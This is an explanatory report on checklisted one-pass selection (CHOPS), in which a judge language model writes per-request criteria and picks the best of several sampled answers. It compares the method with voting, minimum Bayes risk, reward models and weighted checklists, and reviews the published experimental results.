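# Checklisted one-pass selection: a judge model that writes its own criteria and compares all candidate answers in one call

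## What problem does a judge solve, and how can it compare answers?

Checklisted one-pass selection, or CHOPS, is a method for choosing among several answers that a language model has given to the same request. A second language model, the judge, receives the request and all the answers in one prompt. It writes a short checklist of questions that a good answer to that request should satisfy, compares the answers against it, and names the best one. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, introduced the method in *When Life Gives You Samples* (2025).

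CHOPS is one of many techniques that improve a model's output by using more computation when it answers, without further training. Most early work on these techniques dealt with mathematics and code, where a program can often check an answer. Khairi and colleagues wanted a technique that would also work for essays, advice and letters, and in languages other than English.

### Five answers and no answer key

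Suppose someone types: "My upstairs neighbour plays the drums every evening. Write a short note I can leave on the door." A language model builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it always takes the most likely token, it produces a single fixed reply, called the greedy output. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeated runs give different replies, so five runs give five candidates.

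Suppose candidate 1 is a friendly request for the neighbour to stop the noise by nine. Candidates 2 and 5 are friendly in nearly the same words but contain no request. Candidate 3 is four paragraphs long, including one about noise regulations. Candidate 4 is a threat to call the landlord. Most people would choose candidate 1, but the sampling procedure doesn't identify it as the best, and there is no answer key.

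Sampling several answers doesn't help without some way to choose among them. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) found that a random sample from Google's PaLM 2-L was right 28.0% of the time on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the greedy output was right 30.8% of the time. Khairi and colleagues also found, across languages and tasks, that the greedy output was at least as good as the average sample.

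Picking the best of several samples can improve answers substantially. Khairi and colleagues drew five samples per request from Aya Expanse 8B, a small multilingual model, and scored them automatically. For open-ended English requests, the best sample scored on average 38.8% above the greedy output, and the worst scored 51.5% below it. In other languages, the best was 55.5% above and the worst 65.3% below. These figures overstate what a real selector would gain, because the same scorer both picked the best sample and measured it. They still show that a poor choice can lower the score by more than a good choice raises it.

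*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, how often one can pick out the correct sample. On 128 MATH problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the answers chosen by voting or automatic scoring rose, at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%. For more than half the problems, then, the samples included a correct solution that the selection method missed. Software tests, which the drum note lacks, can check each attempt to fix a programming bug. On a benchmark of real bugs with such tests, 250 attempts raised another model's success rate from 15.9% to 56%.

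### Why a vote does not settle it

The simplest selector is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of reasoning for one problem, ignored the reasoning, and kept the final answer that occurred most often. If aᵢ is the final answer in sample i, the winner is the answer a that maximises

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

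where 1(·) equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples from PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues were clear about the limit: the method applies only where final answers come from a fixed set.

Majority voting is easy when responses contain a final answer to count. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) gives the example of five responses to a multiple-choice question, three for option A and two for option B. With free text, the space of possible outputs is practically infinite, and a majority is "no longer directly countable". A note to a neighbour has no final answer to extract, and counting the five notes about the drums as exact strings gives each one vote.

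The obvious fix is to count similar answers instead of identical ones. ModeX does this by linking candidates that share words and phrases, finding the dominant cluster, and returning its most central member. With 16 samples from a Qwen model, it raised the success rate on a coding benchmark from 69.89% to 75.61%. But on the drum notes it would probably return candidate 2 or candidate 5, which resemble each other and contain no request. Agreement is good evidence of correctness when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, but it is much weaker evidence that a letter is well written.

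Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested a similar vote in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, using three models of two to three billion parameters and up to 64 samples per request. Voting by meaning raised accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 29 percentage points, but on open-ended requests it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale. The samples for these requests were nearly alike. For the question "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers from one model opened with the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed.

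Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that results are limited by the samples, not by the selection rule. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the rules they tried on open-ended text favoured either the typical answer or the longest one, and none selected for quality. They also concede that their similarity measure counts answers as alike when they share a template but differ in substance. For example, two notes can have the same friendly opening when only one contains a request. The spread that Khairi and colleagues found among five samples suggests that selecting for quality could improve results, though they used a larger model and a different scorer.

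### Judge models, reward models and calibration

Two kinds of model can do that reading. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to assess other models' answers in text. A reward model gives one answer a numerical score, usually with no written reasoning. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a prompted judge gets its criteria from the prompt, so its user can change them from one task to the next, while a reward model's criteria come from its training data. But a judge's verdict may also shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, or randomness in its sampling.

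The standard way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N candidate answers, gives each answer y a score U(y), and keeps the one with the highest score. Because the model scores each candidate without seeing the others, the procedure depends on calibration, meaning here that scores from separate calls lie on a common scale. An 8 for candidate 1 has to mean the same as an 8 for candidate 2.

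Training on large numbers of comparisons pushes a reward model towards such a scale. A general-purpose judge hasn't had this training. When Khairi and colleagues tried one as the scorer in best-of-N, it "rated all outputs similarly high", and they dropped the idea. They give no figures for this preliminary trial, so it is weak evidence about judges in general. But the result helps explain the appeal of CHOPS, in which the judge never has to give scores that are comparable across calls.

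### Three formats for a judgment

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents every judgment as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates it receives in one call, and R is the result, which may be a set of scores, a ranking, or a selection. The format is independent scoring (also called pointwise) when n = 1, pairwise comparison when n = 2, and listwise judging when n is larger. This report calls listwise judging "joint judging" when the call includes every candidate for the request.

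The table applies the three formats to the drum notes, with invented verdicts.

| Format | What goes into one call | What comes out | Result for the five notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring | The request and one candidate | A score, say from 1 to 10 | Scores of 8, 8, 6, 4 and 8: candidates 1, 2 and 5 tie |
| Pairwise comparison | The request and two candidates | The better of the two, or a tie | Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 because only candidate 1 contains a request; the other pairs need calls of their own |
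| Joint judging | The request and all five candidates | The number of the winner, or a full ranking | "1" |

The prompts are simple. In one sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates a single response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning first and the number last. In the pairwise version, the judge sees responses A and B and decides which is better. A joint prompt numbers all the candidates, and the judge returns the number of the one it picks.

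Scores can be sorted into a ranking, and a full set of pairwise verdicts can often be assembled into one, but the results may disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a judge that scores output A at 5 and output B at 4 but may still prefer B when it sees the two side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. A joint call that returns one winner cannot produce a cycle, but the same judge might choose differently if the list were reordered, because of position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate for its place in the prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the listwise format as giving the judge the most context but also a much harder task.

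### Minimum Bayes risk selection

Anyone who relies on pairwise comparisons needs a rule for turning many small verdicts into one winner. Minimum Bayes risk selection, or MBR, is such a rule. The judge compares each candidate y′ with the other candidates y, every comparison yields a loss L(y, y′), and the candidate with the lowest average loss wins. In the notation of Khairi and colleagues, for a pool Y of N candidates,

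R(y′) ≈ (1/N) Σ L(y, y′), summed over y in Y.

If a defeat counts as a loss of 1 and a win as 0, a note that beats all four rivals has an expected loss of zero. The loss is "expected" because the sampled rivals stand in for everything the model might have written. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) points out that majority voting is the special case that counts only whether two candidates share a final answer.

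Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a variant in which the judge scores each candidate from 1 to 5 while treating another candidate as the reference answer. They sampled 30 candidates per request from each of five Llama models and used a small specialist judge, Prometheus-2-7B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4, this method raised the win rate over greedy output by an average of 3.62 points. Ordinary best-of-N, in which the judge scored candidates without a reference, raised it by 1.74 points. Both methods used the same judge and sampling settings, so this is fairly direct evidence that a judge does better with something to compare against. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates.

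### From repeated sampling to CHOPS

The parts of CHOPS existed before 2025. For example, its judge gives its verdict in double brackets, a format that already appears in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). One of that paper's prompts tells a model to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in double brackets so that a program can find it.

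Joint selection from a single prompt arrived the same year with Universal Self-Consistency. Chen and colleagues sampled several answers, usually eight, put them in one prompt, and had the same model select the most consistent one, so nobody had to extract or count final answers. On grade-school word problems, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% this way and 90.4% with an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, where answers are free-form and an ordinary vote is impossible, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% with greedy output to 67.7%. Shuffling the candidates made little difference. Adding more candidates did not always help, and accuracy on the word problems fell with 16, which Chen and colleagues attributed to weak handling of long prompts and imperfect counting.

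Small models still get uneven results from the method. With a three-billion-parameter model, Ahmed and Elafifi found a gain of 0.33 points out of ten on open-ended requests at eight candidates and no measurable gain at 64. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) prints two sample runs that hint at a reason. The model worked through the candidates step by step on a word problem but went straight to a verdict on a programming task, where it is less obvious what "consistent" means. Two runs prove little, but they suggest that a judge may need to know what to look for.

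Chen and colleagues chose consistency because earlier work had shown models to be unreliable judges of correctness, and they argued that checking whether answers agree is easier than comparing how good they are. But in a side experiment on summarizing long government reports, replacing "most consistent" with "most detailed" in the instruction raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 40.2 to 42.4. So a criterion that suits the task can beat consensus. Somebody has to supply that criterion, though, and "most detailed" would be a poor one for a note about drumming, because the judge might well pick the four-paragraph answer with the noise regulations.

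Checklists offered a way to give a judge criteria. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) traced the low agreement between different judge models to subjective criteria combined with rating scales, and used checklists instead. Later in 2024, other researchers showed that a language model can write a checklist for each individual prompt. Khairi and colleagues name that ability as an inspiration for CHOPS, which combined it with joint judging in June 2025. Like Universal Self-Consistency, CHOPS puts all candidates in one prompt and selects one winner, but its judge looks for the best answer using criteria it has just written. For the drum notes, one checklist item might be "Does the note ask the neighbour for something specific?" Candidates 2 and 5, which a vote by similarity would favour, both fail it.

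## How does checklisted one-pass selection work, step by step?

CHOPS begins after the candidate answers have been generated. Khairi and colleagues gave the judge five candidates per request: the greedy output and four samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Because the greedy output is included, the judge can still pick the answer the user would have received without sampling if all four samples are bad. In a related experiment where the judge compared candidates in pairs, the greedy output won for 35.3% of requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

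The judge in these experiments was Command A, a Cohere model with 111 billion parameters. The method works with any judge whose context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) can hold the request and all the answers.

### The prompt

The CHOPS prompt is a template with three slots, which a program fills with the name of a language, the request, and the candidates. The instructions around the slots are always in English. For example, a judge choosing among five letters written in Japanese reads English instructions, a note that the texts are in Japanese, and then the letters.

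The judge first writes a checklist of questions for the request, each about whether an answer meets a specific criterion. The criteria can come from the request itself, such as a word limit, or from general good sense about that kind of task. Factuality is always highly important, and the judge should consider language and culture where they matter. The questions should be concise and concrete, with none that are unnecessary. The prompt doesn't specify how many to write.

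Each question should also measure one distinct aspect of quality. For example, "Is the letter polite and under 200 words?" has no clear answer for a polite letter of 300 words. If the question is split in two, the letter gets a yes for politeness and a no for length. The clause about culture matters for the Japanese letters because the wrong level of formality could offend the recipient, and a checklist made for English letters might not mention formality.

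Next, the judge compares the candidates against the checklist and writes a brief explanation. It then gives the index of the best candidate as a whole number in double brackets. The prompt puts the request and the candidates after these instructions, followed by a short reminder of the output format.

The order of the output is important because each token depends on everything before it. Call the request x, the pool of candidates Y, the checklist c, the explanation e and the index k. The probability of a complete judgment is then

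P(c, e, k | x, Y) = P(c | x, Y) · P(e | x, Y, c) · P(k | x, Y, c, e).

In the last factor, the index depends on the checklist and explanation that the judge has already written. If the judge wrote the index first, the checklist and explanation could not influence it and could only justify a choice already made.

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

```
CHOPS(request x, language l, candidates y1 ... yN, judge J)
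    prompt ← template filled with l, x and the numbered list y1 ... yN
    output ← J(prompt)      # one call: checklist, explanation, index
    k ← the integer between double brackets in output
    return yk
```

In the second line, the judge writes the criteria and compares the candidates. The surrounding program handles only small tasks, but mistakes in some of them can go unnoticed. For example, if the candidates are numbered 1 to 5 and the parser counts from 0, the program returns the wrong answer, usually without reporting an error.

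Some programs prepare the pool more carefully. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among plans for a workflow in a single call. The program first removes duplicates, keeps at most eight plans, shuffles them and hides their sources. If only one distinct plan remains, it skips the judge. This judge did not consistently beat a majority vote, perhaps partly because removing duplicates hides how often each plan appeared. For letters and advice the loss is probably small, since two samples rarely match word for word.

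### An invented example

This example is an illustration, and everything in it is made up, including the judge's output. A parent writes: "Explain to my eight-year-old why we have leap years. Use two or three sentences and compare it to something she knows." The model produces three candidates:

1. "The Earth takes 365 days and about six hours to go around the Sun. After four years the extra hours add up to a whole day, so we add one to February."
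2. "It's like saving coins in a jar. Every year has a few hours left over, and after ten years we have saved up a whole extra day for February."
3. "The tropical year lasts about 365.2422 days, so the calendar adds a day in most years divisible by four."

The judge writes five questions. The table shows how it might answer them.

| Checklist question | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
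| Q1. Are the facts about the calendar and the Earth's orbit correct? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q2. Does the answer explain that leftover hours add up to an extra day? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q3. Would an eight-year-old understand the wording? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q4. Does the answer compare leap years to something a child knows? | No | Yes | No |
| Q5. Is it two or three sentences long? | Yes | Yes | No |

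The judge writes that candidate 1 is correct and simple but lacks the comparison, candidate 2 has a good comparison but gets the interval between leap years wrong, and candidate 3 is too technical. It ends its explanation with the number 1 in double brackets, and the program returns candidate 1.

A real judge doesn't have to write out a table like this. The prompt calls for questions and a brief explanation, so most of these fifteen answers might not appear in the output.

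### An index, and no rule for reaching it

The original prompt yields one number per request. No candidate gets a score, so a narrow win looks the same as an easy one. In the leap-year example, the output doesn't show that candidate 2 came close or whether candidate 1 is any good.

The prompt also has no rule for turning checklist answers into a verdict. Candidates 1 and 2 each satisfy four of the five questions. The judge in the example preferred candidate 1 because candidate 2 contains a factual error. Another judge following the same prompt might choose candidate 2 because the parent explicitly asked for a comparison. This freedom is useful when the checklist is incomplete. If a fourth candidate satisfied all five questions but called the daughter stupid, a sensible judge would reject it even though a strict count would select it.

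The drawback is that the checklist may not affect the judge's choice. A judge could settle on the longest answer and then write an explanation to match. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, studied this problem in judges that write criteria, compare two answers on each criterion (with ties allowed), and then pick one. When they trained a judge only on whether its final pick was right, its accuracy in picking rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of its comparisons on single criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. When they also rewarded sound comparisons on each criterion and guided the writing of the criteria, both figures rose, to 76.68% and 65.75%. CHOPS involves no such training, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a correct choice is weak evidence that the checklist led to it.

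The judge also sees the candidates when it writes the checklist, which is why Y appears in P(c | x, Y). The question about wording in the example might be there because of candidate 3. Seeing the candidates could make the questions more precise, or it could bias them towards an answer the judge already prefers.

### A score for every candidate

A small change to the prompt makes the judge score every candidate. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prompt. The judge reads all the responses, defines its criteria, then evaluates each response in turn and scores it from 0.0 to 10.0. DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained by the AI company DeepSeek, also scores every candidate.

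If the judge scores every candidate, a program can rank the whole pool, keep the best three, measure how close the candidates were, or train another model on the scores. But the output gets longer with every candidate, and two candidates can tie, which can't happen when the judge has to name one index. The simplest way to break a tie is to have the judge name an index as well.

Written scores may also be rough. Lee, Bai and colleagues compared them with reference rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.497 before any training as a judge, which would mean it ordered about three in four pairs correctly if there were no ties. Training it to write better scores raised the figure to 0.588. The best system reached 0.712. It also wrote an evaluation, but took its scores from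 the model's internal state instead of from the numbers in the text.

### A weighted pass rate

An explicit formula can replace the judge's discretion. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, describe a software library that offers one. Suppose question j on the checklist has a weight wⱼ between 0 and 100, and aⱼ(y) is the answer to that question for candidate y. The score of the candidate is

S(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · 1(aⱼ(y) = yes) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

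where 1(·) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If all weights are equal, S(y) is simply the share of questions with a yes.

With equal weights, candidates 1 and 2 in the leap-year example tie at 0.8, and candidate 3 gets 0.2. If the five questions have weights of 100, 60, 40, 50 and 50, candidate 1 scores 250/300, or 0.83, candidate 2 scores 0.67, and candidate 3 scores 0.33. If the question about the comparison has a weight of 100 and the question about facts has 50, candidate 2 scores higher than candidate 1. The disagreement between the two judges is therefore about weights, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

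In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), the model that writes the checklist also gives each question a weight from 1 to 3. The formula leaves out anything that isn't on the checklist, so the candidate that insults the daughter would win.

Ties are a practical problem because a checklist of n equally weighted questions allows only n + 1 different scores. With five questions and seven candidates, at least two candidates must tie. Zhou and Tan tested checklists on 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer that a benchmark marks as better. Across two ways of writing the checklists and two models to write them, the better answer scored higher in 54% to 75% of the pairs, and the two answers tied in 14% to 35%.

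Unequal weights break some ties, and graded answers break more. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge sees one candidate and one criterion at a time, and the program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. It computes

Δⱼ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

and uses σ(Δⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δⱼ)) as the answer. This equals P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), so an answer that barely meets a criterion might get 0.55 and one that plainly meets it 0.98. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. It also requires a call for every criterion and candidate. Five questions and five candidates would take 25 calls, and the selection would no longer be one-pass.

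### A checklist from a separate call

Some programs write the checklist before judging starts. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses this arrangement as a baseline. The first call contains the request but no candidates. The model identifies the task and the request's stated constraints, outlines what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven questions. A second call compares two candidates against these questions. The checklist comes from P(c | x) instead of P(c | x, Y), so the candidates can't influence it.

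A model that writes the checklist in a separate call may still see the candidate answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the model that writes the criteria also reads the responses, but it is instructed not to repeat them or answer the question itself. The number of calls and what the checklist writer may see are therefore separate design choices.

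The clearest benefit of a second call is that a person can read the checklist and correct it before it affects anything. The same list can also be reused when new candidates arrive. The drawbacks are the extra call and the risk that a list written without seeing the candidates misses the point on which they differ. For the leap-year request, such a list would almost certainly include the comparison and the number of sentences, since the parent mentions both. If every candidate met those two demands, the questions would be correct but wouldn't help the judge choose.

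### Fixed criteria: the BIT.UA judge

The criteria can also stay the same for every request. BIT.UA, a team from the University of Aveiro in Portugal, used fixed criteria in the 2026 edition of BioASQ, a competition in answering biomedical questions from the research literature. The team combined four models, up to six prompts and two sources of context to produce up to 48 candidates per question (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026, *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*). The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, the retrieved documents and the candidates. It scored each candidate from 0 to 1 on correctness, faithfulness to the documents, completeness and overall quality, and added a short rationale. The program kept the best k candidates, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, merged them into one answer.

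Fixed criteria make sense here, because every biomedical answer should be true, supported by the documents and complete. The team can settle the criteria once and compare scores on them across questions. Fixed criteria would work less well for the parent's request. Correctness and completeness roughly cover Q1 and Q2, but BIT.UA's list has no criterion for whether an answer suits an eight-year-old reader. *ActReview* (2026) draws the same contrast for machine-written peer reviews, where a shared rubric captures general requirements but doesn't adapt to a particular paper's weakness.

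Merging also departs from CHOPS, which can only return an existing answer. A merged answer could give the parent the facts from candidate 1 and the jar of coins from candidate 2. It could also copy the ten years.

BIT.UA's results with the judge were mixed. In one part of the second round, its two judge-based entries had F1 scores of 0.31 and 0.32 on list questions, while its entries based on a debate among models scored between 0.18 and 0.25. F1 penalises both missing and superfluous items. On paragraph-length answers, the judge-based entries ranked third and fourth for recall, the share of the reference text they covered, but 49th and 51st for F1, because their answers were wordy. One of these entries kept only the best candidate, so merging answers can't fully explain the wordiness. The entries also used different models, and none had a checklist written for the individual question, so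 the results don't show whether fixed or generated criteria are better.

### Broken output and pools with no good answer

In CHOPS, the judge gives its verdict at the end of its output, so if it reaches the length limit first, the program gets a checklist but no winner. The judge may also name two winners, or a number that belongs to no candidate. The prompt doesn't cover these cases. If the pool contains the greedy output, that is a sensible default, because the user would have received it without selection.

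Zhou and Tan's library avoids many such failures by having the model's provider enforce a fixed structure on the output. If a provider doesn't offer this, the library adds formatting instructions and parses the text. An enforced structure could restrict the index to 1 through 5, but it can't ensure that the judge picks the right one. Lee and colleagues, whose judge writes scores, address the problem during training by always treating a malformed output as worse than any well-formed one.

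A pool with no acceptable answer is harder to handle because the output looks normal. Given three wrong explanations of leap years, CHOPS returns one of them. Rho and Lee (2025) describe the same weakness in best-of-N in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as the pool grew from 1 candidate to 32, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that looks good.

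Their remedy is an "outside option", which lets the people who supply the training data reject every answer. Let Rᵢ be the value of answer i relative to rejecting everything. In their model, the probability that a person rejects all the answers is

1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(Rᵢ)),

and an answer is acceptable if Rᵢ is above zero. A reward model trained on such choices can hold back an answer that falls short, and a system can then draw more samples or pass the request to a human. With a strict threshold, this cut the number of unacceptable answers that got through by 70%.

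CHOPS could adopt the idea by letting the judge answer "none". With a weighted pass rate, the program could require a minimum score, or require the winner to pass the question about facts. By contrast, *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) includes a procedure that checks each candidate against a strict standard and, if none passes, has a judge pick one anyway. That may be reasonable when any answer is better than no answer.

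A minimum score only works if a 0.7 for one request means about the same as a 0.7 for the next, which is a form of the calibration that CHOPS was designed to do without.

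## How well did it choose in the original experiments?

On open-ended requests, an automatic evaluator rated the answers CHOPS picked as clearly better than the greedy output. They were about as good as those a specialised reward model picked. On school mathematics and translation, the reward model chose better. Khairi and colleagues released these results as a preprint in June 2025 and presented them, with some extra measurements, at a conference that November.

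### Models, tasks and the evaluator

Two small multilingual models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3 8B (with its reasoning mode off), wrote the candidate answers. They worked in English, French, German, Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Spanish on three kinds of task. The open-ended requests came from m-ArenaHard v2.0, a set of difficult user prompts that Cohere had machine-translated from English. The math problems came from MGSM, a set of 250 hand-translated grade-school word problems. For translation, the models turned English texts into the other six languages, and the automatic metric XComet-XL compared the results with reference translations.

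For the final tests, Khairi and colleagues drew the four random samples in each pool using min-p sampling with a setting of 0.2. At every step, this removes any token less than a fifth as probable as the most likely one. This makes very bad samples rarer, which matters most outside English, where sample quality varies more.

The original experiments used Command A as the judge because it did well on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of whether a judge prefers the better of two answers. It scored 84.5%, while two versions of GPT-4o scored 81.1% and 85.8%. The experiments compared checklisted one-pass selection with best-of-N selection by INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that topped the leaderboard of the English test RewardBench.

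On open-ended requests, GPT-4o compared each selected answer with the greedy output and recorded a win, loss or tie. The win-rate gain is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In one English test, for example, the published percentages correspond to 116 wins, 101 losses and 33 ties for CHOPS, a gain of (116 − 101)/250, or 6.0 points. This gain means that wins slightly outnumbered losses, not that the selected answer was better 6% of the time and equal otherwise.

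No people rated the answers, but Khairi and colleagues took the useful precaution of developing their methods on separate data and running the test sets only once.

### X-MBR, the cross-lingual rival

The same paper introduced a more expensive selector called crosslingual MBR, or X-MBR, which extends minimum Bayes risk selection. For a request in Japanese, the model writes the usual five candidates in Japanese and three further answers in English. The judge compares each Japanese candidate with the rest of the pool and with the English answers. If Y is the pool and E is the set of extra answers, the winner is the candidate y′ in Y that minimises

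Σ L(y, y′), summed over y in Y ∪ E.

The method adds answers in English, or in Chinese when the request is in English. These answers can't be selected, but they give the judge something better to compare the candidates against, on the theory that the model writes better answers in a language that dominated its training. The method needs about 40 comparisons per request, while CHOPS needs one call.

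Khairi and colleagues tested on development data whether the language of the extra answers mattered. In languages other than English, pairwise selection with no extra answers gained 8.1 points over the greedy output. Adding three answers in the same language raised the gain to 9.7 points, and adding three in English raised it to 12.9. Three in randomly chosen languages gave 9.5, so the benefit seems to come from using a dominant language, not just from making more comparisons.

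For English requests, Chinese evidence raised the average gain from 7.2 to 17.6 points. The higher average did not hold up, because it included a gain of 20.0 points for Qwen that fell to 8.8 on the test requests.

### Results on the three tasks

The table gives the test results. "Other" means the average over the six languages besides English. The greedy column is empty for open-ended requests because the greedy output is the baseline there.

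| Task and measure | Model | Language | Greedy | CHOPS | Reward model | X-MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, win-rate gain | Aya | English | – | +14.4 | +19.6 | +16.8 |
| | Aya | Other | – | +17.3 | +16.3 | +15.7 |
| | Qwen | English | – | +7.6 | +2.0 | +8.8 |
| | Qwen | Other | – | +8.3 | +5.9 | +9.4 |
| Mathematics, accuracy in % | Aya | English | 77.8 | +7.0 | +7.8 | +7.8 |
| | Aya | Other | 69.6 | +6.2 | +9.6 | +7.9 |
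| | Qwen | English | 95.0 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +0.6 |
| | Qwen | Other | 84.4 | +2.2 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| Translation, XComet-XL | Aya | Other | 71.9 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| | Qwen | Other | 76.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 |

Averaged over the two models, CHOPS gained 11.0 points on open-ended requests in English and 12.8 in other languages. The reward model gained 10.8 and 11.0, and X-MBR gained 12.8 and 12.5. The English averages for CHOPS and the reward model are nearly equal only because the reward model was 5.2 points ahead with Aya and CHOPS was 5.6 points ahead with Qwen.

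All three selectors did much better than rules that need less compute. On development data, choosing the candidate with the highest probability under the model did worse than keeping the greedy output. Choosing the candidate that shared the most word pairs with the others gained 5.6 points in English and nothing in other languages. Khairi and colleagues suspect that samples in those languages vary too much in quality for the most typical one to be a good choice.

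In mathematics and translation, the reward model beat CHOPS in every row of the table, though by small margins. A breakdown by language, from pools without min-p, shows the reward model ahead in all 14 combinations of model and language in mathematics and all 12 in translation. In mathematics outside English with Aya, the reward model led by 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, more than half of what CHOPS had gained over the greedy output.

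The preprint's introduction makes CHOPS look somewhat stronger than this because it presents the two new methods together. Its four headline gains are 17.3 points for Aya, 9.4 for Qwen, 6.8 against Google's Gemini and 9.0 for Command A. Judging by the detailed results, only the 17.3 comes from CHOPS, and the other three come from X-MBR. The 17.3 is measured against greedy output, and the reward model was only one point behind CHOPS.

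### A stronger opponent

Khairi and colleagues also compared the selected answers with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger commercial model. They measured the rise in win rate, without subtracting losses. Outside English, Aya's greedy output beat Gemini's answer 25.8% of the time. Selection raised this to 30.9% with CHOPS, 32.7% with the reward model and 33.1% with X-MBR. With the same three methods, Qwen's win rate rose from 42.1% to 47.1%, 48.1% and 48.4%, respectively.

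Averaged over both models, the rise was 5.0 points for CHOPS, 6.4 for the reward model and 6.8 for X-MBR. In English, the rises were 2.8, 4.6 and 2.0 points, respectively.

These figures are naturally smaller than the gains over greedy output. Suppose the sampled answers to a request for a business plan are all worse than Gemini's plan. A selector that picks the best of them will beat the greedy output but still lose to Gemini, so its good choice doesn't improve its score against Gemini.

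It is more surprising that CHOPS and the reward model ranked in a different order in the two comparisons. CHOPS had a small lead outside English against greedy output but was slightly behind against Gemini. If one selector were better at picking open-ended answers, it should lead in both. The simplest explanation is that the two are close in quality and their order depends on chance.

### Command A choosing among its own answers

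In the main tests, Command A, a judge with 111 billion parameters, chose among answers from models with 8 billion. CHOPS may work only because the judge is so much more capable than the writer, in which case a user could skip the selection and ask Command A for the answer. The experiments don't include that comparison, but they do include a test without the size gap, in which Command A both wrote and judged the candidates.

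CHOPS still improved on Command A's greedy output, by 6.0 points in English and 10.7 in other languages. X-MBR improved on it by 7.6 and 10.4 points, and the reward model by 1.6 and 7.5.

Khairi and colleagues report overall averages for this test of 9.0 points for CHOPS, 8.3 for X-MBR and 4.5 for the reward model. The first two numbers appear to be swapped, because averaging the English result with the result for other languages gives 8.4 for CHOPS and 9.0 for X-MBR. This average gives English as much weight as the other six languages combined. If all seven languages count equally, CHOPS gained 10.1 points, X-MBR 10.0 and the reward model 6.6.

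The result is good evidence that the judge doesn't have to be a stronger model than the writer, but weaker evidence that CHOPS beats the reward model in this setting. CHOPS led in five of the seven languages, but Japanese accounts for 60% of its total lead.

However, in preliminary trials with M-Prometheus, a family of smaller models trained as multilingual judges, Khairi and colleagues found that they needed a larger judge to improve on the base model's output. They give no figures for these trials either.

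### Larger pools

Khairi and colleagues chose a small pool of five candidates partly because that size is practical for a busy commercial service. They also tested pools of 1 to 20 samples, using Aya's answers to open-ended requests outside English. Both CHOPS and the reward model improved fastest up to three to five samples, with modest gains after that. CHOPS was ahead of the reward model from about 5 to 15 samples and fell behind with larger pools.

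When a reward model both picked the best sample and measured its quality, the score kept rising up to 40 samples, so the larger pools did contain better answers. This test is circular, since a selector that ranks answers exactly as the measure does can't score lower when it has more samples. But it shows that the other curves flatten at least partly because the selector and GPT-4o rank answers differently.

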